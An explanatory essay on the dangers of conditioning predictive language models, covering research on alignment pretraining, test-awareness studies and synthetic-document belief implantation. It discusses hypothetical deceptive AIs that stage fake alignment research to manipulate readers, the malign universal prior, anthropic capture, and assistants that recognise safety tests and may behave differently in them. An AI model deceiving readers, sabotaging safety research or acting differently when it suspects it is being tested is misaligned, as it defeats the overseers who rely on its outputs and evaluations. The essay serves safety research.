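A game played by a chess engine is harmless to read because the engine has no aims that involve the reader. Text becomes dangerous when its author has harmful aims and can use the text to pursue them, as when an AI writes to deceive the person querying the model. Hubinger and colleagues consider text by humans, even unusual ones, fairly safe, but don't think this is true of text by AIs in general. They say, though, that it would be enough to rule out malign AIs as authors.

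Suppose the model expects a share m of capable AIs to be malign, and that malign and harmless AIs pass a quality check equally often. The chance of a malign AI author is then

P(AI author | prompt) × m

With the 82% from the earlier example and m = 10%, the chance is 8.2%. If AIs get so good that the first factor rises to 99.9%, the chance rises only to about 10%. Halving m would halve the chance. Once AIs write most excellent work, what the model predicts about their character matters more than any further increase in their share.

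In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text can change this expectation. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, including science fiction about evil machines. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. In the third version's documents, AIs chose harmful actions, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In the fourth's, they refused to take such actions.

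To test how each model predicted an AI would act, the researchers told the model it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and the other misaligned but useful for many possible goals. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers or the assistant's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind for each article question.

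| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AIs worked much better than removing text about AI. The benefit also carried over to situations that the documents did not cover, whereas the small harm from documents about misaligned AIs did not. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models expect worse behaviour therefore comes mostly from the model trained without that text. But the word list used to find text about AI flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, and the researchers replaced those documents with repeats of others, so this model's training data differed from the unfiltered model's in more than its text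 about AI.

The researchers then trained all four versions as assistants, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before the training. The version that had read about misaligned AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training more easily corrects a habit that the model has already shown often. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the models lost at most four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability.

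Tice and colleagues showed that a fairly small amount of text can change how a base model expects an AI to act, even though no actual AI has changed. But they measured choices between two written options, and a larger model may not write a research paper in the character it picks in such a test. A model that expects AI assistants to behave well might also expect a far more capable AI not to. The 45% is also not an estimate of how many AIs are malign.

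A prompt might also change what kind of AI the model expects the author to be. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a world in which the major AI developers all use a method that seems safer. One reason to do this instead of simply using the method is that a prompt can also describe more cooperation and testing than developers would manage in reality. The prompt could also include an announcement from developers that some method works, without giving details. A model that is unsure about the method would then become more confident in it, but a model that is sure it fails would infer a mistake or a deception. Like any added detail, each such condition also makes a hidden AI more plausible. Hubinger and colleagues see the idea mainly as a backup, because it depends on having a good method for aligning powerful AIs, and they don't think anyone has one.

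### Whether conditioning is safe only in a safe future

Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking a model for text from the future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist then, but very dangerous if they are likely to, because the model may predict text written by one of them. Unless someone finds a way around this problem, they say, conditioning will help only in worlds that would have been fine without it, and so won't reduce the overall risk from AI.

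We can test the argument with a simple calculation. Let d be the chance of a disaster if nobody uses the model, and a the chance that the predicted page comes from a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such a page is always fatal. Suppose a safe page contains research that lowers the remaining risk by a fraction h.

First, suppose the model can tell which future is coming, so the page is dangerous exactly when a disaster was coming anyway. The total risk is then d, whether or not anyone reads the page. Hubinger and colleagues describe this case, and their conclusion is correct for it.

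If the model is as uncertain as we are, the page is a separate gamble. The total risk is

a + (1 − a) × d × (1 − h)

and reading the page lowers the risk only if

h > [a / (1 − a)] / [d / (1 − d)]

If a = d, the right side is 1, so no research could be good enough. If a and d are both 20% and the research halves the remaining risk, the total risk rises from 20% to 28%. This result is worse than the one in Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

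Reading helps only if the page is safer than the future as a whole. Asking about the near future makes the page safer. If a dangerous AI has a 2% chance of appearing each year, the chance is about 33% over twenty years but 6% over three. If research from three years ahead halved the 33% risk, the total risk, including the 6% from reading the page, would be about 22%. But three years of research may not help much, and a prompt that asks for more than people would normally achieve in that time makes a dangerous AI a more likely author. If that condition multiplied the 6% by four, the total would be about 36%, and not reading would be safer. By the earlier bound, a condition with a probability of one in four could multiply the risk this much in the worst case.

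Changing the model's expectations could also help. The danger of a page depends on the AI the model predicts, while the danger of the future depends on the AIs people build, so training like that of Tice and colleagues might lower a without changing d. Similarly, a model that has read too many stories about evil AIs might predict a dangerous page in a safe world.

But a model that is too optimistic about AI would also make mistakes in its research. If we asked it for a report from 2030 on how developers made their AIs safe, it might describe a method that works in the predicted world only because the model predicts that AIs will behave well. Even if the report contained no deception and was harmless to read, people who followed it could build a dangerous AI.

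## When the likeliest author wants to manipulate the reader

A predicted report can mislead people by mistake, but its author may also want to mislead them. Suppose someone conditions a model on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing a year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish one that soon, so, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model may infer that a deceptive AI published the "solution" to manipulate the people querying the model. This AI is a manipulative author, a source that writes to influence whoever reads the model's prediction. It doesn't exist in our world, and the model may have no aims of its own, but if the model accurately predicts what such an AI would write, the reader gets a text meant to deceive them.

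In Lucassen and Hubinger's story, an AI has secretly taken over the predicted world. It makes the humans there do fake alignment research for a thousand years, because it expects people in other worlds to ask a predictive model for this kind of history. If those people build an AI from the research, they will be running code that the hidden AI wrote. For the plan to work, the AI needs a reason to care about readers it will never meet. It also has to produce the observations they ask for, and its text has to remain harmful when a model predicts it imperfectly.

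### Why an AI would write for readers in another world

An AI that has read about people using predictive models to look into imagined worlds might suspect that its own world is one of them, since it can't rule this out however real its surroundings look. If so, its text may reach people outside who will act on it.

Lucassen and Hubinger also mention two motives that don't require this suspicion. One is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a large enough universe contains many distant agents who reason alike, so each agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. An AI might do distant AIs a favour, such as helping them gain influence over people who query a model, and take its own decision as evidence that they are doing the same for it.

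The other motive comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying gains you nothing now, but before the toss, a person who would pay could expect to gain $4,950. A hidden AI could apply the same reasoning to its own existence. In worlds where it has gained power, it would spend a small share of its resources staging the research, so that people in worlds where it never existed might read a model's prediction of its text and build something that serves its aims.

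The AI might give up very little by staging the research. If it expects to control its world for a billion years, a thousand years is a millionth of that time. Staging the research is then worthwhile if it has more than about a one in a million chance of gaining the AI another world of equal value.

An AI that is sure its world is real, and that cares only about what its actions cause, has none of these motives. Nobody knows how many advanced AIs would reason in these ways. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many deceptive AIs probably won't care about fooling us, but say the danger remains as long as some do and the predictive model has learned that they do. Lucassen and Hubinger also ask whether friendly AIs might try to reach us in the same way, which would make some texts from hidden AIs helpful.

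### Arranging what the reader asks to see

A hidden AI that controls the predicted world can deceive the experts who approve a solution, or write their reports itself. Removing AI-written text from the training data would not exclude this AI as a source, because it could manipulate humans into writing what it wants, as Hubinger and colleagues note.

The AI also has to guess what people will ask for. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that it can do this almost perfectly, and that it knows which part of the output people will read. Researchers have published ideas for prompts, which would help it guess, but it couldn't read prompts that nobody had published. For example, an AI in a world that split off from ours recently could read Jermyn's post and learn that somebody may want an alignment textbook from the year 4000.

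Each doubtful step lowers s, the probability that a hidden AI meets the condition. Suppose a quarter of such AIs have the motive, half of those guess the condition, and four fifths of those arrange it. Then s is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. In the earlier example with s = 0.1, the model gave a 91% probability to a natural world, rather than 50%. But if this reassured people and they asked for something ten times less likely, the two kinds of world would be equally likely again.

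The AI could also hide its traces on the internet. If it left clear ones, the model would be nearly certain whether such an AI existed, and separate runs would tend to be all safe or all dangerous. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that hiding them can keep the model unsure, so that the risk in each run is independent. The average probability of a manipulated world stays the same. If it is 10%, ten runs that are either all safe or all manipulated have a 10% chance of including at least one manipulated run, while ten independent runs have a 65% chance.

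Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict malign superintelligences before anyone has built one, when the training data contains no real examples. A good predictor should always give some probability to such an AI existing, and observing an achievement that humans are unlikely to manage raises that probability.

### Whether an imitated deceiver is dangerous

A model can't predict exactly what a more intelligent AI would write, so the reader would get a poor imitation of a superintelligence, which might be no more persuasive than a villain's speech in a novel.

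Hubinger and colleagues reply that even a poor imitation could be harmful. If a human alignment researcher tried as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do, it would be unwise to trust the researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. With hundreds of such people, they say, the danger could become existential. A model needs only to know that such an AI could exist and might try to do dangerous things, as people already do.

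This reply is convincing about trust. A deceiver puts errors where they expect nobody to look, while an honest author's mistakes can fall anywhere in a paper. Suppose a reader checks 90% of the steps in an argument. They will miss an honest mistake about 10% of the time, but they will always miss a deliberate one if the deceiver guesses correctly which steps they skip. A deceiver can therefore do more damage than an honest author of the same ability.

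It is less clear that reading the text would be fatal. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that it always would be, and Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the people querying the model lose immediately. They make these pessimistic assumptions to find out which prompts would be safe even in the worst case. A human-level deceiver might write a flawed plan that careful readers reject. The risk should grow with the model's ability and depends on what people do with the text. For example, running a predicted program on a computer connected to the internet is more dangerous than having several people check it for faults.

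Jermyn proposed a way to expose a hostile author. The prompt would describe a world in which humans have promised control of their weapons and factories to any AI that passes a very hard test, even though handing over control would do humanity great harm. An AI with harmful aims should come forward to claim control, while an aligned one should not. People could then ask the model what observers in that world see. Jermyn recognised that an AI might refuse such offers as a rule, to avoid being rejected by people who test predicted AIs. So he made the offer more believable, for example by having a country that faces defeat in war promise control to an AI that helps to destroy its enemy.

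He doesn't think any such test would catch an AI that harms people only subtly, such as one that steers humanity towards making paperclips over a million years while people believe they are choosing freely. A reader of his post added that people can't safely study a subtle manipulator's text in detail, because reading it gives the manipulator a way to influence them.

### The older argument about the universal prior

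Researchers discussed this worry for an idealised predictor that uses the universal prior before they applied it to language models. This prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives every computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. The probability of a piece of data is the total weight of the programs that print it.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior is "malign". Mark Xu gives a fuller account in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we use the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out the person's typing. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in that simulation. The prior ignores running time, so the third program may get the most weight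 if it is the shortest.

The inhabitants may have aims of their own. If they find that their universe has very simple laws, they can infer that a short program describes it and that this program has weight in other people's predictions. They could then look for the parts of their universe that a short program would be likely to output, and write their predictions there. They would predict accurately for as long as this gained them weight, then change their predictions when we faced an important decision.

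Xu bases his estimates on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. He guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading out the result, and that a reasonable range for such a universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations describing an important human decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the description of the other universe would be only a small part of any program that fits them.

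The inhabitants can also concentrate their effort on a few cases. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, the inhabitants could give the important decisions in those universes a billion to a trillion times more weight by predicting only them instead of trying to predict everything.

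One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to lie must be longer than one that never lies. Xu answers that the program only has to describe a universe whose inhabitants choose this strategy themselves. Another objection is that inhabitants of many universes would have opposed aims, so their influence would cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe may have most of the influence, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, or that the inhabitants could agree to take turns.

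The universal prior guarantees some accuracy. If a k-bit program prints the true data, the predictor gives those data a probability of at least 2^(−k), so its total penalty (log loss, in natural logs) is at most 0.69 × k, however long the data are. For k = 1,000, the limit is about 693. Each prediction that gives the truth only a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the penalty, so the predictor can make at most 150 such mistakes, but they could all fall on the decisions that matter most.

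A program that made a deceptive prediction would lose its weight when the true data arrived, but people might already have acted on the prediction. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers using the universal prior to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. That person really does the thinking, and the predictor later receives the text. When people use a prompt to get two thousand years of research from an imaginary world, nobody ever does the research, so nobody can check the prediction against the true text.

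### Anthropic capture

In the story about a thousand years of fake research, the AI lives in the predicted world and has to arrange events there. In what Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture, the model gives substantial probability to its training data coming from a simulation. (Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one is a particular observer.) The people or AIs running the simulation can change it at any time, and they don't have to deceive reviewers because they produce the observations directly. The model might predict ordinary events up to a certain point and then predict that the simulators intervene.

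A future malign AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence it. The predictor would then assign a high prior probability to being in a simulation, whatever the prompt. An unlikely prompt can also raise that probability. For example, people might condition on a random number generator producing the one number that makes the predicted world safe. That outcome would be rare in the physical world, but a simulator could easily arrange it.

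By Bayes' rule,

odds of a simulation after an observation = odds before × P(observation | simulation) / P(observation | physical world)

If the simulators copy our world exactly until they intervene, the last fraction is 1 for everything we observe before then, and the odds don't change. To lower the odds, people would need an observation that is less likely in a simulation than in the physical world. But simulators who want the model to trust its observations have no reason to leave out such evidence, and they can show a photograph of a data centre or a signed statement about how developers collected the training data as easily as anything else.

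Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful conditioning can't solve this problem. The model's prior probability of being in a simulation sets another floor, and no condition less likely than that is safe. When the worry is a hidden AI, people can lower the floor by training on older data, from a time when a superintelligence was less likely to exist. That wouldn't help here, since simulators can simulate any date.

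As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a model that has learned to predict only what one physical process, the developers' actual data collection, will record. A simulated data collection would be a different process, so its output would be irrelevant to the model's predictions. A model might instead have learned to predict data from an unknown source, in which case its predictions would account for every process that could have produced the same data, including simulations. Hubinger and colleagues think people would have to inspect a model's internal workings to be confident it was the first kind.

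They also consider whether training would leave out the simulation idea, since it doesn't help the model predict its training data. It might, but a model that learned a very general way to search for explanations would consider this one too. A model could also refuse to be influenced by such simulators, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but that would make it more like an agent with a policy than a predictor.

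The formula with n and c leaves out anthropic capture. Lucassen and Hubinger explicitly assume that the model can't consider the possibility that its whole world is a simulation, so their numbers apply only to the case where an AI is hidden inside the predicted world.

### Whether any of this applies to a language model

A reader of Jermyn's post feared that a prompt describing a world without further simulations would lead the model to predict a world where a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was staging events so that we would simulate it. The reader argued that this could happen because the universal prior is malign. Jermyn replied that the universal prior's preference for short programs needn't matter here, because a language model learns its prior from an enormous amount of data about our world. He saw no reason for it to prefer short descriptions to likely events.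 He also asked why an AI staging strange events would be more likely than humans doing something strange.

His reply weakens the argument about simple universes more than the one about a hidden AI. The hidden AI argument doesn't depend on a preference for short programs, only on the AI having some prior probability and on a condition that humans are much less likely to meet. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi likewise says that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. A reviewer of Xu's post similarly thinks the argument threatens any sufficiently powerful predictor that favours simple explanations, explains its own observations rather than the world as a whole, and can work out what kinds of civilisation would run simulations.

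The reviewer illustrated this with a being whom wizards have summoned to save their world. The being easily works out the laws of that world, but those laws don't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid. Being in a simulation would explain this, because simulators would be most interested in the one whose decisions matter. A second reader objected that abstract arguments rarely move people this far, and found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. The reviewer answered that, for a predictor that explains only its own observations, the simulation would be astronomically more likely, so a modest allowance for doubt would not be enough.

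Others doubt that the argument works even for the ideal predictor. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist raised the question in 2024, and the discussion focused on computing power. Real computers can only approximate the universal prior, and a program inside the approximation has less computing power than the whole. For the argument to work, understanding such a predictor well enough to control it must be much easier than running it. Someone replied that this is not unusual, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

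In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth explained in April 2025 why he had come to take the argument more seriously. A predictor using the universal prior assigns low probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this mistake might leave the predictor open to attack, but he still has many reservations. A reader of the post remained unconvinced, noting that any system people could build would use an approximation of the prior, and the argument might not apply to that.

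Today's language models do too little computing per token to simulate a civilisation that reasons about us in detail. But a model can use the idea of such a civilisation without simulating it, much as a novelist can write about one. The reader would then get only the model's guess at the inhabitants' plan.

This difference also came up in another exchange under Jermyn's post, where the reader who had brought up AlphaFold called it science fiction to imagine that a model could simulate whole worlds. Simulating two thousand years of history, the reader argued, would either take an enormous amount of computing or drift far from what would really happen, and a very capable model would know this. The reader expected such a model to compare hundreds of theories about economics, history and science, as a forecaster would, and thought that a prompt which merely "primes" the model's imagination would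 be no safer than directly asking for the textbook. Jermyn answered that he used "simulation" loosely. He meant that the model could predict observations as if from a simulation, with a detailed understanding of how people think and only basic knowledge of the physical world, such as that human bodies are fragile.

If the sceptic is right, a model can't work out a superintelligence's scheme in detail, but it can't work out two thousand years of research either. These limits probably affect the research more, because a real solution has to be correct at every step, while a harmful one only has to look correct to its readers and contain one serious flaw. A model could therefore be able to write a convincing fake well before it can write a real solution.

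### Which steps have evidence

The experiments by Andreas and Karvonen support the claim that models infer facts about a text's source. Tice and colleagues found some evidence that models expect AIs to behave badly. But their experiments told each model that it was an AI assistant, so they didn't test whether a model that sees an improbable success infers that a hostile AI produced it.

The later steps are supported only by argument. Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor Lucassen and Hubinger tested whether a model attributes an unlikely event to a hidden AI, or whether the text it then predicts is more deceptive. Any account of the hidden AI's motives has to rely on theories about how an advanced AI would make decisions. Anthropic capture also depends on whether training produces a model that considers simulations, which nobody has established.

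Researchers could test for this by giving a base model increasingly improbable reports of success and measuring how often it continues with the discovery that an AI staged them. The results would be hard to interpret. Most stories with this twist are fiction, so the model might just be predicting a thriller. A competent deceiver would also keep the discovery out of the text, so its report would read like an honest one. Researchers would have to look for the difference in the model's internal estimate of who wrote the report.

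## When the model recognises the prompt as made up

When a prompt contains an improbable report of success, a more obvious explanation than a hidden AI is that somebody made the report up to see how a model would continue. People do this constantly, and a prompt can contain any claim its writer likes. Recent training data may even include Jermyn's post about Alice and the textbook from the year 4000, where he explains what such prompts are for.

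Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model may therefore find a sufficiently unlikely observation easier to explain as a prompt than as a record of something that happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every million texts a model might have to continue are prompts. One prompt in 10,000 claims to contain the solution to a famous problem, and one other text in a billion really does. Then

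odds that the text is a prompt = (1,000 × 1/10,000) / (999,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 100

The prompt writer plays the same role in this calculation as the hidden AI in the formula with n and c. But prompt writers certainly exist, so the prior for this explanation is much higher. Adding evidence to the prompt doesn't help much either, because a prompt writer can type in endorsements from respected researchers, which a forger would rarely get for a fake paper.

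### What the model might predict instead

A model that treats the text as a prompt might write more of the prompt. If the text asks for a proof, the model might add further requirements, because a longer prompt would probably have included some. Training the model to meet the condition doesn't avoid this, because people still have to type a question into the trained model, and it could predict a longer question.

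The model might also infer that the text comes from a collection of prompts posted online, and write the next entry. Even a model that predicts only what would reach its training data could do this, because such collections reach training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest either removing prompts from the training data or adding evidence that the text is not part of a collection.

A model may take a prompt as fiction if the prompt contradicts itself or known facts, as seemed to happen with a future date in the early tests. A model conditioned on a video that subtly violates the laws of physics might predict the next scene of an animated film. A second AI might produce more consistent observations, but the model could recognise that AI's work and predict more of it. The second AI could instead act as a judge. Someone could then condition the model on the judge reporting a dog in a picture,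 without supplying the picture.

People in the predicted world may also notice something odd. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a model predict an interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious how the answers are being used, and the predicted Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation. Some real people believe this about themselves, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to predict a person who believes it. The prediction goes wrong if the predicted Gates changes his behaviour because of evidence the real Gates would never see.

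### When the model predicts itself

The model may also infer that it wrote the text itself, because after it has generated a few pages, almost all the text it is continuing is its own. If it does, its best prediction is whatever it would write next.

This leaves nothing for the prediction to be right or wrong about. Suppose the next word is either "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. If a person is writing, q is accurate only if it matches how often such people write "yes". But if the program draws the word using the model's own probabilities, "yes" comes up with probability q whatever q is, so every value of q is accurate. The average penalty is

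−q log(q) − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

which is 0.69 when q is one half and falls to zero when q is 0 or 1. A system that looked for the lowest penalty would therefore be completely confident, and "yes" and "no" would serve it equally well. Pretraining doesn't reward this, because the training text is already fixed when the model predicts it. But it also doesn't tell us what a model will do once it infers that it is the author.

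If the model's text were indistinguishable from a person's, the model would have no reason to infer that a model wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the text will be that good, because many things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that continues Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors may get some of the factors wrong. It can then find the mistake by multiplying the factors, and infer that the writer had to guess. Such small signs add up. If each page doubles the odds that a model wrote the text, ten pages multiply them by 1,024.

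Hubinger and colleagues don't think it is a safety problem in itself if a model recognises a prompt as made up or writes more of the prompt. Either would make a model nearly useless, so they expect AI developers to fix both for commercial reasons. They worry more about what happens when people act on the model's predictions.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Suppose someone trains a model on past share prices and news articles and asks it for the price of a share one year from now. If traders will act on the answer and the model takes this into account, it has to predict the effects of its own prediction. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the model predicts a fall, people sell in response, and the price falls.

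Let f(x) be the price that results if the model predicts x and traders read the prediction. The prediction is correct if x is a fixed point of f, meaning f(x) = x. Suppose the price would be 100 if nobody made a prediction. If the model predicts less than 80, traders sell and the price goes to 40. Otherwise they buy and it goes to 120. Then 40 and 120 are both correct predictions, but 100, the price without any prediction, is wrong.

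Accuracy alone doesn't decide between 40 and 120. But real outcomes are never quite certain, so a model that chose whichever prediction would score best would choose the outcome that is easier to forecast. That could well be the lower price, since shares in a ruined company don't move much. More generally, such a model would favour predictions that make the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues note that this is bad because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

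People might refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicts that it will end badly. The model would then have an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to readers, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. A prediction that looks bad can still come true. For example, all shareholders would prefer a company's share price to rise, but each one who reads that it will fall does better by selling.

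Nobody knows whether a predictive model would behave like this. The model's predictions never influenced its training data, and the data contain no cases where they should have, so training neither rewarded nor penalised accounting for the effects of its predictions. The data do include people reasoning about how others will react to a forecast. A model might imitate this reasoning for a few steps and stop, or it might look for a prediction that stays true after people have read it.

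One remedy is to condition on a world where nobody reads the prediction. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that nobody reads the prediction because a deceptive AI has already taken over. Letting a random number decide whether anyone reads the prediction would make that world less strange, but other AIs might still work out what the model would have predicted and tell people. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the predicted world probably can't contain any powerful AIs.

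Another remedy is to ask only about the past, which a prediction can't change. The model's predictions would have to account for the fact that it is not in the past itself. The model might also treat the fact that somebody eventually built it as fixed, and predict only histories that lead to it. Even if the predicted world doesn't contain this model, it might contain a similar one that would probably make the same predictions. The best solution would be a model whose predictions never depend on their own effects, but those effects take so many forms that this is hard even to define.

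### Why a disguise is likely to fail

People could try to avoid this by making prompts that the model can't tell from real observations. For example, they could train a second model to spot made-up prompts and use only the prompts it accepts as real. The second model would have to be at least as good at spotting them as the main model.

Hubinger and colleagues think such attempts are unlikely to succeed, again because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but checking them takes a single multiplication. If someone today invented a newspaper from 2050 that claimed to print the factors, they would have to print wrong ones, and a capable model could multiply them and find the error.

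The cryptographic signatures that Hubinger and colleagues suggested to guard against forgery have the same weakness. If the researchers haven't signed an endorsement, the person writing the prompt can't produce a valid signature, and a capable model could check the one in the prompt and find it invalid.

The person writing the prompt could leave out whatever is hard to fake and let the model fill in the gap with its best guess. But if the only missing details are the ones nobody could fake, their absence is evidence that the prompt is made up. It would also be hard to be sure that every hard-to-fake detail had been left out.

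### Answering as if the condition were real

Hubinger and colleagues therefore place more hope in a model that recognises a made-up prompt and answers it anyway. Such a model would predict what its cameras would most likely show if the condition were true, not how a typed question would continue. If it recognised text as its own, it would predict what would follow if that text had appeared on the internet. Similarly, a student can know that the trains in an exam question are made up and still work out when they meet.

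Whether training leads to this behaviour depends on which kinds of solution a network learns most easily. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain but find it plausible. As with anthropic capture, it would help if the model had learned to predict only one particular data collection process.

If this works, the person who wrote the prompt is ruled out as a source, but the other possible sources keep their relative probabilities. In the earlier example of the breakthrough paper, an AI would still be the author 82% of the time after the strict check.

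Today's assistants answer prompts instead of extending them, so later training has solved the simplest version of the problem. It is harder to show that they answer as if the condition were real. An assistant might recognise that a situation is invented and behave differently. The best evidence on this comes from safety tests.

### How well models recognise a test

Developers test assistants in invented situations, and some assistants notice. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe an early case in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was searching a text for information when it remarked that somebody might have put the information there as a joke or to test its attention.

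In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks.

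Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They compiled 20 questions about where a transcript came from, including four from Needham and colleagues, and chose up to five for each model, because a question that worked well for one model could work badly for another. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored best.

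These scores come from asking models about tests, and the question itself could make a model suspicious. If it raises suspicion equally for all transcripts, AUROC doesn't change, but Li and colleagues can't rule out an uneven effect. Nobody has checked whether the models answered honestly. Some of the scores may also reflect writing style. When six models rated one another's transcripts from real use, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model had produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

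Models also mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and in 80% by the end. They also cite a finding that, during training aimed only at improving its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested. Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so how often they mention tests is only a lower bound on how often they recognise them. Changing the internal signals associated with recognising tests also changed how models behaved in safety tests, so recognition can affect behaviour.

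Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models could tell simulated sessions with Claude Code, a programming assistant, from real ones. They started with records of real sessions by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and had an AI summarise the tasks. They then reran those tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, with another AI playing the user and supplying the results of the assistant's actions. The models saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and were asked which was the test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

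The models were much better at telling simulated transcripts from real ones when the task itself was unusual. In these scenarios, the assistant works inside an AI company and has a chance to sabotage AI safety research. All the models rated the simulated transcripts as more test-like than the real ones. Without being asked, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of these scenarios when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues say this recognition may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for such high-stakes tasks.

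This suggests that realistic detail might not be enough for a prompt from an unlikely world either. Accurately imitating a scientific journal removes clues from the context, but a paper that solves a famous problem is still improbable. However, these experiments tested whether assistants could recognise a test, so they did not measure whether a base model recognises an invented paper as a prompt.

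### Training on documents instead of stating the claim

Developers can avoid stating an unlikely claim in the prompt by training the model on documents in which the claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works, building on a method by Wang and colleagues from the same year. An AI writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a detailed description of a world where the claim is true. The developers then train the model to predict these documents, as in pretraining.

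Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as an assistant. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a marker at the start of each synthetic document because, without the marker and the web pages, the model brought up the claim in unrelated answers. For comparison, they also stated the claims in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and tried editing the model's parameters directly.

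They judged how deeply a model believed a claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as true statements. Prompts and documents both usually led models to use the claims in related tasks. For example, a model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F would use 450°F in code for a smart oven. Direct editing did poorly throughout.

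The difference appeared when someone challenged the claim. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the claim fell sharply in models that had only read it in a prompt, and slightly in models trained on documents. Most document-trained models held their position through four rounds of argument with another AI. In a separate test on six claims, letting a model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

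Documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish implanted false claims from true ones using the internal state of a smaller model. The table shows the results for claims implanted with documents.

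| Kind of claim | Example | Did the classifiers detect the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible event after the model's data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible event before the data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
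| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

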